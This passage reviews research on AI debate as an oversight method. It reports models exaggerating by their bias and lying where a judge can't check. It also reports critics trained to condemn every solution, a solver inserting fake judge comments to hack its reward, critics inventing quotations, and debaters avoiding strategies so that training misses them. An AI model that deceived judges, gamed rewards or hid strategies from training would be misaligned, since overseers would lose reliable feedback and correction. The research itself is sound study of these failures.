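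A proof that honesty is an equilibrium also doesn't show that training will reach it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on debate has neglected how a model learns the right answers at all. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could go in circles. Both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

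A debater could also prevent training from working. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems that avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument it wants to hide from people. The judge would then see a debate in which neither side refuted the other, and might take this as proof.

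Buhl and colleagues list what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research assistant honest. Training must have come close to the best possible play, with no highly rewarded strategies left untried. Human judges must usually reward correct answers, and the debate rules must prevent obfuscated arguments. The assistant must also stay honest once it is in use, which they hope to achieve by continuing to train it. Even then, they expect some wrong answers, so they limit the argument to settings where a few mistakes can't do serious harm. They don't think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind, mainly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a system has tried all its good strategies.

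## Do AI debaters reveal what they know in practice?

Language models reveal far more than the biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, who can reveal only a range that contains the state. In June 2026, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the adviser's role to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Each time, the model received the state, its own bias and both sides' payoffs, then sent one message. A statistical program, rather than a judge, estimated the state from each of the 12,000 messages. The researchers scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for the exact state.

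| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Score of the language models | Amount the models added to a state of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.035 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.077 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.130 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.2 times as much as the equilibrium allows, and they exaggerated by roughly the size of their bias. With a bias of 0.08, they reported a state of 0.5 as about 0.56 and a state of 0.6 as about 0.66. These reports are too high to be honest, but they aren't pooling, because different states lead to different reports, so a judge who knows the bias can subtract it. If reports were always 0.08 too high, even a judge who believed them would lose only 0.0064 on average, a quarter of her loss in the equilibrium.

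This pattern isn't an equilibrium, because an adviser gains by exaggerating more once the judge allows for the bias. The models got no feedback, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would exaggerate more over time, as Minozzi and Woon's human advisers did.

The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff or stressed honesty. Some models may not have understood the game. When asked which decision each side wanted, Claude was right 15 times out of 15 and Llama only once. Leaving Llama out barely changes the results, though. The experiment had only one adviser and no training, so the models' openness may just come from their earlier training as helpful assistants.

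### When the judge can check some claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies advice that the judge can partly check, again with one adviser. In its game, MixTalk, the adviser represents a job applicant, an insurance claimant or someone selling a used car. The adviser knows 12 or 24 facts, and the judge has to guess them all. Half of the facts are checkable, but the judge can make only a few checks, and each one lowers its score. The adviser gains when the judge overestimates certain facts. It loses a little for each claim it makes and is penalized if a check exposes a lie.

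Five language models played both roles. The table shows how they behaved as advisers in the 12-fact version. The scores give more weight to facts that matter more to the adviser, and those for false claims also depend on how far each claim was from the truth.

| Adviser | Facts left out | False claims the judge could check | False claims the judge couldn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
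| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

Grok, Kimi and GPT-5 mini lied more where the judge couldn't catch them. GPT-4.1 mini told no lies but left out about half of what mattered.

Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as the adviser and GPT-5 mini as the judge. When claims were free and the judge couldn't check any of them, Grok lied much more. When the judge automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. The judge's guesses were most accurate under this second rule and least accurate when claims were free.

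Leaving things out works best against a judge who draws no conclusions from silence. In the 24-fact version, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini barely lowered their guesses for facts the adviser left out, staying close to the usual average. Silence isn't always suspicious here, since the adviser gives something up to make a claim, but these judges came close to Milgrom and Roberts' naive judge.

The models that were better at persuading weren't consistently better at judging. Kimi ranked second of the five as an adviser but fourth as a judge, while Gemini ranked fourth as an adviser and first as a judge.

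### Arguing for what the model believes

AI debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue better for what they believe. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They dropped questions where rewording changed a model's answer, leaving 145, mostly moral dilemmas.

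When the debaters spoke at the same time, each argued both sides of every question. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate.

The judge's own opinions could also explain why debaters won more often when defending their beliefs. The judge made 24 judgements on each question, with different debaters and speaking orders, and on average chose the same side in about 85% of them. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, they would have that advantage even if they argued equally well for both sides. In fact, when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it usually rated the one against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether debate favours the truth.

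The models also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge who would disagree with its belief. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when given no description. Ottaviani and Sørensen's advisers similarly lean toward their listener's view when they want to look competent. If both debaters do this, the judge hears only what she already thinks.

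### A critic that is free to agree

A critic can be more useful when a question has a right answer and the judge can check the critic's objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the judge heard only from the solver.

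The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often judges worked through the problem themselves in a sample of cases where their verdict was right.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
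|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

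Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks its claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings. Neither held in the last two, where judges tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it. Five pairings can't show which condition matters more. The team has since found that judges do much worse when the critic is wrong, which suggests that even the better judges partly follow the critic without checking.

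Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism brought no measurable improvement.

These critics were not trained to win. When they made mistakes, they usually approved a bad solution, especially in the puzzles, rather than inventing a flaw in a good one.

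### Critics trained to win

In early work on debate training, researchers assigned each debater a side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. In newer experiments, the solver chooses its own answer, so researchers can also see whether training makes the answers more accurate.

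In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-30B on competition maths, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. One copy proposed a solution and the other criticised it, and their rewards were completely opposed. The solutions became more accurate, improving more than when the solver trained without a critic but less than when it trained on the right answers.

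But the critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in strong, emotional language. The judge accepted these criticisms and rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes began by agreeing with the solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

This is pooling by the critic, which Wells and colleagues blame on the rules. The critic gained only when the judge rejected the solution, so it had no reason to admit that a solution was correct, and it had the last word. With a stronger judge, the same pattern emerged more slowly. Each result comes from a single training run, but these rewards would give the critic an incentive to condemn every solution in any run.

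### Does debate training stop models from fooling the judge?

A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. (RLAIF means training a model on feedback from another AI.) One model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both solver and critic on hard maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

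The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained the solver on them directly.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then fell, even though the judge kept giving it higher rewards. The solver had learned tricks such as adding comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90% of its solutions.

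With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to it. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the right answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training. But part of the difference may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate.

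Over training, Kenton and colleagues' critic also went from often admitting that solutions were correct to rarely doing so, even though it was instructed by default to confirm correct solutions and object only to real errors. A version told to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. So the critic could probably have told the judge much more than it did.

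A critic that always objects can still help, because the judge can check its reasons. The judge learns nothing from the claim "this is wrong" if the critic makes it every time, but the critic can point to a real gap only when one exists. The trained critic often pointed to real gaps, and the judge found these objections convincing. When it quibbled over the wording of a problem instead, it rarely won a majority of the votes.

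This balance depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words per criticism. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

A weaker judge made the critic more dishonest. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fifty words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the normal judge's level, though a reply made no difference when the judge was the normal one.

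Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy reached a similar peak. This is a mild test, because a model can drop an instruction that lowers its reward more easily than an aim it acquired in earlier training. But when the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training, though the solver's accuracy still rose.

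### Does the critic need training at all?

Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution. They then simulated training the debaters by favouring the solutions and criticisms that did best with a weaker judge. The 28 questions covered programming, puzzles and formal proofs.

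In programming and formal proofs, favouring the solutions the judge rated highest could lower accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this problem, but choosing the most effective criticisms gave no further measurable gain.

Arcadia Alignment notes that its questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. Its method also only chooses among existing answers, so it can't produce tricks that a model would discover only through long training, such as the kind of reward hacking that Kenton and colleagues saw. This limit may be why the two teams disagree.

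### Bad incentives or failed learning?

The critics that condemned everything had learned what their rewards encouraged, so more training would probably only have made them better at it. Prover-estimator debate is meant to provide better incentives, because the estimator does best by giving accurate probabilities. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried to train models to play it, but had much less success.

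The experiments used reading-comprehension questions and small Llama models with one, three or eight billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for human judgement at the end of each debate. Training penalised the estimator for inaccurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

Guan and Hou say that the debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information, but their measurements suggest that the debaters hardly learned. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also barely changed from the model it started from, so it can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities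 near 50% even though it had the whole passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a basic mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way training works, not just small scale, but their experiment is too limited to support this. Training updated the prover only once every five rounds, so the smallest model had at most 20 updates. The provers often broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it, so the estimator had nothing sensible to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof also requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover, but in this experiment both started as the same model.

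The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the incentives would work if the models could play the game properly. It shows that good incentives are not enough when models can't yet break down an argument or estimate probabilities. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on its own first, and testing hidden flaws only once both debaters have learned the basics.

### Rewarding a critic for agreeing

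The critics trained by Wells and by Kenton and their colleagues had the opposite problem. They learned well, but from rewards that never favoured agreement. The researchers who ran the programming and puzzle experiments have proposed a "mixed-sum" reward that might fix this. If the debaters disagree, the winner gains and the loser loses, as usual. If they agree on a correct answer, neither gains nor loses. If they agree on a wrong answer, both lose.

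Suppose winning a disagreement is worth 1 and losing it −1. Suppose also that the judge sides with the truth 80% of the time when the debaters disagree and accepts any solution they agree on. The critic's average rewards are then as follows.

| Solution | Critic's choice | Purely opposed rewards | Mixed-sum rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agree | −1 | 0 |
| Correct | Object | −0.6 | −0.6 |
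| Wrong | Agree | −1 | −1 if the error comes to light, otherwise 0 |
| Wrong | Object | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With purely opposed rewards, the critic does better by objecting whether the solution is correct or wrong, so the judge learns nothing from its objection. With mixed-sum rewards, the critic does best by agreeing with correct solutions and objecting to wrong ones. This is a separating pattern, but as with the original debate rewards, it holds only for the kinds of question where the judge is right more than half the time after a disagreement.

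The solver's incentives become weaker, however. If the critic behaves as intended, the solver scores 0 instead of 1 for a correct solution and still scores −0.6 for a wrong one. A solver could even gain by making a correct solution look wrong, so that the critic objects and probably loses. Without an answer key, somebody still has to notice when both debaters are wrong, which is hardest on the questions where the judge most needs help.

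As of June 2026, the team hoped to train debaters with both kinds of reward but had no results from training with the mixed-sum version. The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who allowed draws in some preliminary runs and found that debate then did no better than training without a critic. But allowing a draw isn't the same as penalising both debaters for a shared mistake, so those runs don't settle whether the mixed-sum reward would work.
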